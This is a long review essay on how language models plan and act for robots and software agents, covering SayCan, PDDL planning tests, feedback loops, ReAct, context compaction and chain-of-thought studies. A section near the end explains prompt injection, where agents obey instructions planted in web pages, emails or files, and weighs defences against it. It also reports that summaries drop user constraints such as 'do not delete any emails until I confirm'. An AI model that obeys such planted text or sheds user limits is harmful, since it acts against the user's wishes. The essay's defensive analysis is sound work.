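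The success estimates roughly halved SayCan's planning errors, from 33% to 16%, though Ahn and colleagues describe the improvement as nearly doubling performance. The improvement was much larger on 11 instructions that tested whether the system took account of the robot's current state, such as whether it was already holding the can it was asked to put on the counter. SayCan planned 64% of these correctly, compared with 18% without the success estimates.

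SayCan's main weakness is that it chooses one skill at a time and never checks whether the whole sequence achieves the goal. On long tasks, most failures happened because the language model stopped early, for example after bringing one of two objects.

The system also struggled with negation. Ahn and colleagues reduced this problem by having the model write an explanation before it scored the skills. When someone asked for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, the model restated the request and concluded that it should bring the lime soda. The software then added this explanation to the prompt, so the expanded instruction affected which skill the robot chose. The paper shows only a few such successes, so it is hard to tell how reliable the method was.

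### Robots that write their own subtasks

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. In 2025, Physical Intelligence's Hi Robot and π0.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 added written subtasks between the user's request and the movements. These subtasks don't have to come from a fixed list.

Either the model that produces the movement also writes the subtask, or a separate model writes it, according to *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026). *PDRVLA* (2026) uses a single model, whose language part writes the current subtask and adds it to the original instruction. The rest of the model acts on both.

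*τ0-VLA* (2026) describes a system with separate high-level and low-level parts. At each step, the high-level part updates its memory of what has happened and writes a subtask that fits the current scene. For the spilled drink, this might be "pick up the sponge". The high-level part can also spend extra computation on a subtask before committing to it. The low-level part receives the written subtask, the camera images and the robot's physical state, and outputs a short sequence of movements. When the high-level part changes the subtask to "wipe the table", the low-level part switches to it.

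Sometimes one model expands an instruction for another to carry out. In *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026), the acting model predicts both movements and video of the task, and it was trained on videos with detailed captions. A vision-language model therefore rewrites each subtask as a detailed description in the same format as those captions.

Much of the work still isn't done in words. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) gives the example of grasping a pot lid, where the robot might move up 22 steps, left 23 and down 23, and then close its gripper. The instruction "grasp pot-lid" contains none of these numbers, so the low-level part of the system has to get them from the scene.

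A subtask can go wrong in either of the ways that SayCan's two factors address. *TouchWorld* (2026) distinguishes a subtask that is wrong for the scene from one that is right but outside what the robot learned to do. In its tests, a planner with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), trained on the phases of the tasks and given a memory of earlier steps, did better than a planner with 32 billion that had not been trained for the tasks. General knowledge about housework seems to have helped less than knowledge of how this robot's tasks are divided into phases.

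It is hard to tell how much the written subtasks themselves help. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) reports tests of a system on a real robot. The full system writes reasoning and a subtask, predicts an image of the future scene, and reasons again before acting. It succeeded 69% of the time with only the written subtask and 67% with only the predicted image. On long tasks, the full system did 25 to 40 percentage points better than either of these versions. Every version scored 90% on hanging up a cup, which takes a single step.

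These results show that describing a subtask in words isn't enough for long tasks, but they don't show how the robot would do with neither words nor images. The first stage of written reasoning, which helps the system identify its next subgoal, added 6 points overall, mostly on multi-step tasks.

The difference looks far larger in SayCan's own comparison. When Ahn and colleagues gave the user's full instruction directly to the policy, the robot completed none of the tasks. But the policy had been trained on short skill descriptions, and it failed even when asked for a single skill in everyday wording. The result shows that the policy needed instructions in a familiar form, but not that breaking instructions into steps made the difference.

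### The objection that language models can't plan

Suppose the robot in the kitchen has one gripper and is already holding the empty drink can. It can't pick up the sponge until it puts the can down, and if it puts the can in the spill, it will create more work. A good plan has to account for how each step affects the others.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that people mistake knowledge about plans for the ability to plan. Language models can list the steps a wedding or a kitchen clean-up involves. Assembling those steps into a sequence that works is a separate ability, and a reader who never has to carry out the plan may not notice that the model lacks it.

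Researchers in automated planning can test whether a plan can be executed. They describe the task in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, listing each action's preconditions and effects. For example, picking up a sponge might require an empty gripper, and afterwards the gripper would no longer be empty. A program can then check every step of the plan against these rules.

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 in this way and found that only about 12% of its plans worked, averaged across several kinds of task. In one of these, Blocksworld, the goal is to stack blocks in a given order. GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems described in plain English, each with three to five blocks. Of 50 people who each tried one Blocksworld problem, 39 solved it. When the researchers gave the actions misleading names, so that "pickup"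 became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast", GPT-4 solved only one. The problems were logically the same, which suggests that GPT-4 relied on familiar words more than on the rules.

Valmeekam and colleagues also ran 50 of GPT-4's failed Blocksworld plans through a checker called VAL, gave GPT-4 the list of errors, and let it retry up to 15 times. It eventually corrected 82% of the plans, in fewer than four rounds on average. It corrected 70% on a set of delivery problems, but only 10% on the version of Blocksworld with misleading names.

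Kambhampati and colleagues generalise this into the LLM-Modulo framework, in which a language model proposes plans and external checkers accept or criticise them before the system acts on them. Every accepted plan therefore satisfies the checkers' rules. They don't trust the model to check its own work, because when GPT-4 criticised its own answers to map-colouring problems, it rejected correct ones and ended up doing worse.

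The framework is convincing wherever someone can write down the rules. This is much harder in a kitchen, where the rules would have to cover wet sponges, sticky drawers and people who move things. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that language models could help write the rules, with people checking them.

Reasoning models have since done better. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave the same 600 Blocksworld problems to o1-preview, an early version of o1. It solved 97.8% of them, and 52.8% when the names were misleading, but only 23.6% of ordinary problems that needed at least 20 steps. It recognised just 27% of impossible problems as impossible, and for 54% it wrote a full plan anyway. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) concluded that reasoning models were much better than earlier models at proposing plans, but still made enough mistakes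 to need a checker.

More recent models do well on much harder tests. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new problems of eight kinds, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models received the rules in PDDL and couldn't use tools. The researchers then replaced all the names with random strings. Scorpion Maidu, in the last row of the table, is a conventional planning program that won a section of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

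| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains of thought showed that it often recognised well-known puzzles despite the random names, so memory may have helped. But on the four kinds of problem it never recognised, it solved only 7 fewer than before, out of 141. This is strong evidence against the claim that language models can only retrieve plans they have seen. Gemini's advantage over the planner Scorpion Maidu was uneven. It solved all 45 problems in one domain where the planner solved 30, but only 16 in another where the planner solved 31.

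The old objection therefore no longer holds as a general claim about what language models can do, but two parts of it still stand. Conventional planners usually solve these problems within seconds on a single processor core, while the models need huge amounts of hardware. The models' plans are also not guaranteed to be valid. Corrêa and colleagues checked every plan and threw out the invalid ones, but a robot without a checker might have started to carry them out.

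These scores also don't show whether a model can direct a robot in a kitchen. A PDDL problem states every object, action and effect in advance, so the model doesn't have to work out what the user wants or whether the gripper can reach an object. The tests measure how well a model assembles a plan but leave out most of instruction expansion and grounding.

### Words, code and formal languages

If a checker needs formal rules, it might seem better to write the plan in a formal language from the start. Plain English can be ambiguous even in Blocksworld. If block A is on C and C is on B, whether A is on B depends on whether "on" means "directly on" or "anywhere above". Valmeekam and colleagues used PDDL for their impossible problems partly so that o1-preview couldn't exploit this kind of ambiguity.

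Earlier models could do worse with the more precise PDDL than with English. In the 2023 tests, with one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 Blocksworld problems in English and only 75 in PDDL, presumably because it had seen far more English. On the delivery problems, it solved 28 of 200 in both formats.

How much PDDL helps now depends on the model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares models answering directly with a system that uses PDDL. The system made GPT-5.4 much more reliable, with perfect scores on three of four problem sets and over 90% on the fourth. It raised the smaller GPT-5-mini's average from 77% to 92%. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 97% with or without it.

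Code falls somewhere between English and PDDL. It can store a result under a name, pass it to another step and call a routine that handles the details. *THREAD* (Schroeder, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) gave language models this kind of structure while letting them write most of the content in words. For the spilled drink, the main process might write "find a sponge" and pause. A second process would search the cupboards, starting further processes if it needed them, and return only the sponge's location. The main process would then continue without reading through the whole search.

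In a simulated household where the agent acts through text, GPT-3.5 completed 95.5% of tasks with THREAD, compared with 53.7% with ReAct, which keeps reasoning and actions in one running text. CodeLlama-7b, a small model specialised in code, scored 91% with THREAD, while Llama-2-7b, a general model of the same size, scored 22%. Familiarity with code may have helped CodeLlama-7b use the format. However, its score fell to 62% when its examples were no longer specific to each type of task.

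English is still useful at the start, when the request is vague and the robot has to work out what the user wants. Once the goal is clear, code and PDDL are better for keeping track of dependencies, but plans written in them still need grounding. A syntactically valid program can call a routine to pick up a sponge that is in a locked cupboard, and a PDDL checker will catch the problem only if its description of the kitchen includes the lock.

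## Correcting the plan as results come in

A plan can pass every check and still fail once the robot starts to move. The sponge may slip out of the gripper, or somebody may have already put it away. A robot that follows its original plan without checking the results will drive to the table without the sponge. SayCan avoided some of these failures by re-estimating each skill's chance of success as it went along. But its language model received no feedback on whether the last skill had worked, and chose the next one as if it had.

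In a closed loop, the model rereads the whole text, including the latest result, before it writes each step. If "pick up the sponge" is followed by "failed", the model will most likely write another attempt, but after "no sponge in view" it is more likely to write a step to search for it. The model needs no separate procedure for changing its plan, because every new line changes which continuations are probable.

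### Three robots that read their own results

Huang and colleagues tested this loop in three settings, using language models with a few examples in the prompt and no extra training. Besides success reports and object lists, the feedback in one setting included progress descriptions, which listed the subgoals achieved so far. In a demonstration with no reported success rates, the model could also ask a person questions, such as which drink they would prefer.

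The first setting was a simulated arm that moved up to four coloured blocks and three bowls around a table. The researchers added random noise to the camera image and to the arm's aim, and ran 50 episodes of each of eight tasks. Four of the tasks show the range of results:

| Task | Trained policy, told when to stop | Planner with object list only | With success reports | With progress descriptions |
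|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up one block and place it | 74% | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| Stack all the blocks | 32% | 4% | 10% | 26% |
| Put all the blocks in one bowl | 94% | 52% | 46% | 56% |
| Put the blocks in matching bowls | 0% | 56% | 70% | 82% |

The trained policy is a network that acts on the whole instruction without a language model to plan for it. Its training included the first three tasks but not the last.

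For the progress descriptions, the language model first wrote a list of subgoals, such as "the red block is in the red bowl". After each move, software checked which subgoals were currently true in the simulator and added those to the prompt. The model then wrote down what was left to do. If the arm knocked a block out of place, the prompt no longer listed that block's subgoal as achieved, and the model could send the arm back for the block.

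On the matching bowls, this feedback raised successes from 28 to 41 out of 50. On stacking, successes rose from 2 to 13, still below the trained policy's 16. A report that the tower has fallen lets the robot start again, but doesn't make its arm more accurate. On the single bowl, the three planners succeeded 26, 23 and 28 times, so feedback made no clear difference.

The trained policy scored much lower when it wasn't told when to stop. Its success rate at stacking the blocks fell from 32% to 2%. Knowing that a task is finished is therefore a large part of the problem, and a written record of progress can supply that knowledge.

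In the second setting, a real arm had to finish a stack of three blocks or sort toy fruit from bottles. The researchers again disturbed its aim (by 4 mm according to the main text, and by 7 to 15 mm according to the appendix). A planner that received a list of objects only at the start succeeded in 20% of runs. Updating the list after every step raised this to 45%, success reports alone gave 40%, and the two together gave 90%. The combination helped so much because the two kinds of feedback dealt with different failures. Without new object lists, the planner couldn't account for objects that had been out of sight at the start, and without success reports it didn't retry a failed grasp. There were only ten runs of each task, so 90% means 18 successes out of 20.

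The third setting was SayCan's kitchen. Over 120 trials, SayCan alone completed 30.8% of tasks. Adding success reports raised this to 48.7%, and also adding object lists raised it to 60.4%. When people deliberately made the robot's skills fail in some trials, SayCan never succeeded on two tasks that combined driving with handling objects, including a request for something to clean up a spilled Coke. The version with both kinds of feedback succeeded on those tasks 75% of the time.

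These experiments are good evidence that feedback helps, but they can't show how much of the gain came from putting it into words, because no version received the same information in another form. The progress descriptions in the simulation also came with an extra chain of thought, so the rise from 56% to 82% combines the effects of better information and written reasoning.

The feedback was also unusually accurate. In the first setting it came from the simulator's records, and in the kitchen people supplied the object lists. Only the real tabletop arm got all its feedback from its own software. When Huang and colleagues tried two automatic recognisers on ten kitchen episodes, the more accurate one missed 28% of the objects.

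### Acting with and without written thoughts

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) objected in *ReAct* that the robots' "inner monologue" contained hardly any inner thoughts. It consisted mostly of observations and remaining tasks. They wanted agents to write more freely, for example to guess where a pepper shaker is likely to be or work out why a search had failed.

An ordinary agent chooses each action from a set A, while a ReAct agent chooses from A ∪ L, where L is the set of everything it could write in words. An item from L, called a thought, has no effect on the outside world and produces no observation. It only becomes part of the text that the agent reads before its next choice.

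Yao and colleagues compared this with an agent whose prompt contained the same worked examples with the thoughts deleted. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, the model played 134 unfamiliar games with each of six prompts. With the best prompt, it completed 71% of games with thoughts and 45% without. Even the worst prompt with thoughts scored 48%. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, thoughts raised the share of purchases that met every requirement from 30.1% to 40.0%. Without thoughts, the agent tended to lose track of its subgoals or of where things were.

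A version of ReAct restricted to the kind of text that Huang and colleagues' robots used scored 53% in ALFWorld with its best prompt, compared with 71% for ReAct. Averaged over all six prompts, the gap was half as large (48% against 57%).

Thoughts helped much less with answering questions from Wikipedia. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several articles, the agent got 27.4% right with thoughts and 25.7% without. A plain chain of thought with no searching did slightly better, at 29.4%. In a sample of failures that the researchers read by hand, invented facts accounted for 56% of the plain chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. However, 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, compared with 16% for the plain chain of thought. The agent often got stuck repeating the same thought and action.

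In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) doubted that the content of the thoughts explained the gains in ALFWorld. They replaced the thoughts in the examples with stock phrases containing no information about the task. GPT-4's success rate rose from 23.3% to 36.6%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 27.6% to 30%. Moving all the guidance to the start of each example, instead of spreading it among the actions, helped both models even more. Verma and colleagues concluded that the agents depended mainly on examples that closely resembled the task.

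Their results support this for the GPT models but not for Claude Opus, the highest-scoring model with ordinary thoughts. Its success rate fell from 56.6% to 30% with the stock phrases. This may be because useful thoughts help a model that can use them, while weaker models mostly copied the pattern of the examples.

The models in both of these studies had learned to write before anyone used them to choose actions. In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) taught an agent both skills at the same time. An agent that learns by imitation usually trains only on a demonstrator's actions, but theirs also trained on the demonstrator's thoughts at each step. One part of the network learned to write the thought, and another learned to choose an action given that thought.

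The training data came from a program that solves BabyAI, a simulated world of rooms, locked doors and coloured objects, because no recordings of people thinking aloud were available. Fixed rules turned the program's internal state into sentences such as "open red door to explore". After training on a million episodes, an agent that learned from both these sentences and the program's actions succeeded in 96.2% of new environments, compared with 91.2% for an agent that learned only from the actions. The gap was wider on missions that were longer or more complicated than those in training.

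Hu and Clune also trained a network of nearly the same design as the thinking agent's without showing it any thoughts, and it scored only 65.5%. It had probably just trained badly, since it did far worse than the simpler agent that copied actions, so its score probably exaggerates the benefit of the thoughts. A fairer comparison is with an action-copying network of the same size that saw twice as many episodes, which scored 92.7%, 3.5 points below the thinking agent. Even this gap doesn't isolate the value of language, because the sentences revealed the solver's current goal, which would be useful to a learner in any format.

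### Keeping a task going when the text no longer fits

The agents in these experiments could keep most or all of their history in view, but the history of a coding agent that works for hours eventually exceeds the context window. Performance can suffer well before that. *Slipstream* (2026) describes context rot, in which models become less accurate as their context grows, even if all the relevant information is still there. It cites measured drops of between 13.9% and 85%.

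Anthropic describes three remedies in its documentation for developers:

- **Compaction** replaces the history with a summary.
- **Clearing** deletes old tool results that the agent could fetch again, but keeps a record that it made the call.
- **Note files** sit outside the context window, and the agent reads them back when it needs them. A to-do list is a note file of this kind if the agent updates it as it finishes each item.

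Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, combines summaries with notes that last from one session to the next.

*CompactionRL* (2026) describes how compaction usually works. When little room remains in the context window, the software adds an instruction to summarise. The model writes a summary, and the software builds a shorter context from it and an exact copy of the latest environment state. In *RECAP* (2026), the summary covers the progress so far, the main observations and possible next steps. Developers can train a model to write better summaries by rewarding it when the whole task succeeds. That reward is an imprecise measure of a summary's quality, because many later actions, and perhaps several later summaries, also affect the result.

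In 2025, Anthropic reported that clearing old material improved its agents' performance by 29% on an internal set of search tasks, and that adding note files raised the improvement to 39%. In a 100-turn web search test, clearing cut token use by 84%. These are the company's figures for its own product, from tests that outsiders can't inspect.

Deleting old observations can work as well as summarising them. In *The Complexity Trap* (2025), software agents using Qwen3-Coder 480B solved 54.8% of problems with old observations hidden and 53.8% with them summarised by a model. Hiding them was also cheaper. For much of this work, the recent history seems to be enough.

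Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test in *CompAct-Bench*. They collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, and stopped a successful run of each a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. One of twelve models then condensed the history to about a tenth of its length, and the original agent continued from the summary. The agent finished only 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve.

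The summaries account for only part of the shortfall. An agent that has solved a task three times might still fail on the fourth attempt. Here it could also take no more steps than the successful run had needed, so spending a few steps rereading a file could make it fail.

The losses occurred on web searches, where success fell from 52.9% with an early summary to 34.6% with a late one. On programming tasks, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. An agent writing a program saves its progress in files, so it depends less on the summary than an agent searching the web, whose evidence exists only in the text. Chen and colleagues checked this by giving the agent the unfinished program without a summary. When it took over three quarters of the way through, it still completed 71.9% of the programming tasks. When it took over a quarter of the way through, it did slightly better without the summary than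 with it (66.7% against 64.0%).

Saved files also help explain the much milder results in Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They gave agents long projects, such as rebuilding a program from scratch or reproducing a research paper, and varied how early the software summarized the context. For two models with context windows of a million tokens, summarizing at 160,000 tokens rather than 380,000 made little difference. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, scored 0.38 on reproducing research papers with the earliest summaries and about 0.60 when summaries came at 260,000 tokens or later. Keeping a full copy of the old context on disk didn't improve any model's results.

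Scores like these can hide the loss of important instructions, however. The program-rebuilding task had three rules against cheating, stated only in the first message: no copying of the original, no internet access, and an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out about one of these rules, and the tenth left out about two. In real sessions between programmers and agents, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

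This weakens the claim that text can serve as both memory and instructions. A summary good enough to finish the job may still record the user's conditions poorly. The obvious remedy is to copy the user's instructions word for word into every new context. The agents in the comparison of hiding and summarising kept their original task prompt this way, so they couldn't lose its rules.

### How a wrong entry becomes a fact

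An agent's notes often don't record the source of a claim. "The table is dry" looks the same whether the robot inspected the table or a faulty detector reported success. Huang and colleagues noticed that a detector's errors have different effects depending on their type. A false report of failure makes the robot waste time on another attempt, while a false report of success lets it carry on with a false belief about the room.

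Summaries can introduce the same problem even when no sensor is faulty. Chen and colleagues found that summaries sometimes turned tentative evidence into a settled conclusion. An agent that had written "this may be the right person" would resume from a note that the person had been identified, and it tended to stop too early. When a summary left something out, the agent was more likely to repeat work until it ran out of steps, which is at least easy to spot.

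A model that can see its own past errors also seems to make more of them, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. This is plausibly because a language model writes whatever fits the text so far, and after a page of wrong answers, another wrong answer fits. Self-conditioning is worse than the independent errors assumed in the formula p^k, because earlier errors make later steps less reliable.

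Several remedies have had mixed results. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped it keep going for longer, but this works only if the task doesn't depend on anything older. Prompting the model to check its own work didn't fully solve the problem, and it used up the context window faster. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect appeared in models of every size tested, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, but disappeared when the models wrote a chain of thought before each answer.

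Training can also leave an agent unable to abandon a bad idea. In an early version of thought cloning, the agent always received perfect thoughts during training. When it had to write its own, it mistakenly decided at step 53 of one episode to pick up a blue box, and it kept trying until the episode ended at step 2,880. Hu and Clune discovered the cause by reading the agent's thoughts. They then gradually replaced the perfect thoughts in training with the agent's own, so that it could practise recovering from bad ones.

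The safest remedy is to check the actual state again. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, software rebuilt the list of achieved subgoals from the blocks' actual positions after every move, so earlier errors in the list couldn't carry over. A coding agent can do something similar by rerunning its tests instead of relying on a note that they passed. This is harder for a search agent, whose note may be its only record of a page it read hours earlier. It could at least store the page's address and exact wording along with its conclusion.

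### When an observation is read as an order

In one of Huang and colleagues' demonstrations, a person gave the robot a new goal partway through a task and later told it to finish the previous task. The model switched correctly both times. When somebody said "please stop", it ended the task, although none of its examples covered such a request. These instructions reached the model through the same prompt as the object lists and success reports.

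Taking new instructions from the running text is useful when the text comes from the user, but dangerous when an agent reads web pages, emails or files written by strangers. If any of this material contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the agent may obey it. This is called prompt injection, and it happens because observations and instructions both reach the agent as text. The agent can copy a page perfectly and still follow a stranger's instructions instead of the user's.

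Ordinary computers also keep programs and data in the same memory, but an operating system can mark a region as data, and the processor will then not execute it. A language model has no equivalent. Software can label a passage as untrusted, but the label is one more input to the prediction, and the passage still affects what the model writes next.

One defence is to train models to give the developer's and user's messages priority over anything that arrives through a tool. Another is to screen incoming text with a separate classifier. Both can make attacks less likely to work, but neither offers a guarantee. If a defence stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better, so a score against a fixed list of old attacks is weak evidence of safety.

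Users can also tell an agent to ask before it does anything irreversible, but compaction can remove that instruction if it exists only in the context. An experiment that Salle and colleagues cite found that summaries preserved constraints such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" only about 17% of the time. Most of the models tested were open-weight and had smaller context windows than today's leading systems, so the figure may be too low for the leading systems. A summary could also omit the fact that a request came from a stranger and list it among the agent's own next steps.

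Enforcing such limits outside the text is safer. If the software requires a person's approval for every deletion, the rule holds even if the agent forgets it. A robot with a fixed list of skills is similarly protected, because text it reads on a cereal box can't make it do something that isn't on the list. But an injected order can still misuse a permitted action, such as by sending an email to the wrong address, and people who have to approve dozens of actions an hour may stop reading the requests.

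A stricter design uses separate models for planning and for reading untrusted material. One model writes the plan from the user's request alone and never sees the untrusted material. The second model reads that material but has no tools, and it can return only a value of a fixed type, such as a date or a price. An instruction hidden in a web page then can't add a step to the plan, although it can still make the second model return a false price. This design is less flexible. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague asks for in an email, the plan has to come from the email, and the agent can't carry it out without following instructions that someone other than the user wrote.

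## When written reasoning improves answers, and when it does not

The third premise, that writing out steps improves results, can mean three things. Writing more tokens might help regardless of their content, because each one brings another forward pass. Writing intermediate results might help because later steps can build on them. Or the steps might help because of what they mean in ordinary language. A chain of thought that makes sense to a reader is also longer than a bare answer and stores intermediate results, so comparing the two can't show which of these properties matters.

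People can understand a model by reading its monologue only if it is at least roughly true that the model's answers depend on what the words mean. Experiments in which models wrote rows of dots instead of reasoning tested whether extra computation alone improves answers. The dots did not help Wei and colleagues' models on school mathematics, so the gains from prompting those models to reason in words need another explanation.

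### The early prompting experiments

Wei and colleagues put eight example problems in the prompt, either with only the answers or with the working written out. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, Google's PaLM model solved 17.9% when the examples gave only answers and 56.9% when they included the working.

Writing only an equation before the answer helped the model little on GSM8K, though it helped on problems that took one or two steps. The equation for a short problem is easy to read off, but the model apparently needed sentences to work out the equation for a longer one. This supports the claim about stored results and suggests that the words also helped. The style of the words mattered much less. Three people wrote separate sets of worked examples, one of them also wrote a terser set, and all four sets led to much better results than examples that gave only answers.

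Using this method, models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. On single-step problems, even the large models gained very little or lost accuracy.

Written reasoning can improve answers even without worked examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added only the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. They called the model once to write the reasoning, then again with that reasoning in the prompt to complete a sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is". A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions improved from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Eight examples with bare answers raised its MultiArith score to only 33.8%, so seeing examples can't account for the improvement.

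Some of the other gains depended on how the researchers asked for the final answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need background knowledge, the added sentence seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8% with one request, but lowered it from 54.3% to 52.3% with a plainer one. Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the model that scored 12.7% probably often failed to give a usable yes or no. The arithmetic gains were similar with either request. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy with both.

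Least-to-most prompting gives the model more help with breaking a problem up. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The model first lists simpler subproblems, then solves them in order, and the software adds each answer to the prompt for the next one. One test was to join the last letters of a list of words, so that "think, machine, learning" becomes "keg". The chain-of-thought examples joined all the letters from scratch, while the least-to-most examples added "g" to "ke", the earlier answer for "think, machine".

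With four words, the model got 94.0% right with least-to-most prompting and 84.2% with chain-of-thought prompting. With twelve words, the scores were 74.0% and 31.8%. It got none right when it answered directly. The difference was even larger on SCAN, a test of translating commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. On long commands, least-to-most prompting scored 99.7%, while chain-of-thought prompting scored 16.2%, no better than the 16.7% for answering directly.

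These are probably the best early results for separating the effect of storing results from the effect of writing sensible steps, since both methods produced sensible steps but only least-to-most prompting systematically reused earlier answers. The least-to-most prompts were also longer, but giving the chain-of-thought method eight examples raised its score on twelve-word lists to only 38.4%.

Least-to-most prompting had a small advantage on GSM8K (62.4% against 60.9%), which was clearest on problems that took at least five steps. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost all of the remaining problems if a person wrote the list of subproblems, so the hard part was finding the right subproblems. A prompt that taught this for mathematics didn't carry over to common-sense questions.

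### Training on checkable answers

Prompting depends on whatever habits of reasoning a model has picked up from its training text. Reinforcement learning can strengthen the habits that lead to correct answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published an unusually full account of this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, by repeating a short procedure:

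1. Give the model a problem whose answer software can check, such as a competition question with a numerical answer or a program that has to pass tests.
2. Have it write 16 responses, each with some reasoning followed by an answer.
3. Reward each response for a correct answer, and for marking clearly where the reasoning ends and the answer begins.
4. Compare the rewards within the group, and adjust the network so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

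The comparison in the last step uses a simple formula. If a response has reward r, its score is

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. Suppose four of the answers are correct and all 16 responses have the right format. Each correct response then scores about 1.7 and each incorrect one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct, or all 16 are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the problem provides no training signal. The model therefore learns from problems that it solves some of the time.

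This reward does not depend on whether the reasoning is sound. Every token in a response receives the same score, so if the answer is right, training reinforces mistaken steps as strongly as good ones.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on problems from the 2024 AIME, the mathematics competition mentioned earlier, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The responses also grew steadily longer, although the reward didn't favour length. Both accuracy and length jumped after 8,200 training steps, when DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. This suggests that the old limit had been cutting off useful work. The prompt asked for reasoning from the start, so the rise from 15.6% reflects improvements in the reasoning and anything else the network learned, rather than the difference between answering with and without reasoning.

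R1-Zero also began to write "wait" much more often. In one printed example, it stopped in the middle of its algebra, wrote that it was having an "aha moment", and started again. DeepSeek treated this as a sign that the model had learned to reconsider its work. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) objects to reading such phrases as evidence of thought. The objection is fair about the phrase itself, since a model can write "wait" and then carry on exactly as before. The wording also doesn't show whether the restart helped.

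The reasoning chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To train the released model, R1, DeepSeek started with several thousand examples of conversational reasoning and added a reward for the share of words in the right language. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the language reward made the reasoning easier to read but made the model perform slightly worse.

### Which tasks benefit

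By 2024, hundreds of papers had used chains of thought, mostly on mathematics. In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), Sprague, Yin and colleagues examined how far the benefit extended. They searched the papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with a direct answer, with 1,218 comparisons in total. On average, a chain of thought raised scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking objects), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories, the average score was 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without.

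Sprague and colleagues then ran their own tests, with 14 models on 20 datasets, and found the same pattern. It also appeared within MMLU, a test with multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects. A chain of thought improved MMLU scores a little, and as much as 95% of that gain came from questions where either the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

"To CoT or not to CoT?" calls a problem symbolic if it has a natural, widely agreed translation into a formal system, as "12 × 4" does. One non-symbolic problem asks where on a river somebody could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. The answer is a waterfall, and once the model has thought of that, it has hardly any steps left.

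The researchers separated planning from execution to see which part of solving symbolic problems benefits from written reasoning. A model first turned each problem into a plan, written as a Python program for mathematics and a set of logical formulas for logic. It then either answered directly from the plan or worked through it step by step. In another version, ordinary software ran the plan. Having a plan explained little of the improvement over direct answers. Most of it came from working through the steps, which software usually did better than the model. This fits the claim about stored results, because a system most needs to keep track of them when executing a plan.

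The survey covered models that people had prompted to reason, before training like DeepSeek's became common. Many newer models let the user switch reasoning on or off, which allows a cleaner comparison. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, scored 63% on the 2024 AIME with reasoning on and 24% with it off. But its responses still averaged 4,062 tokens with reasoning off, compared with 11,394 with it on. The "off" setting had only shortened the reasoning, so the 39-point gap probably understates how much written steps contributed.

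Tests of newer models have mostly found gains in the same areas. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises the OptimalThinkingBench benchmark, in which reasoning generally helped with algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games. It brought little or no benefit on simple factual questions and in 72 subject areas that the benchmark lists. In *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (2026), reasoning-trained versions of models consistently beat instruction-trained versions on five tasks of recalling facts and tracking changes, often by a wide margin.

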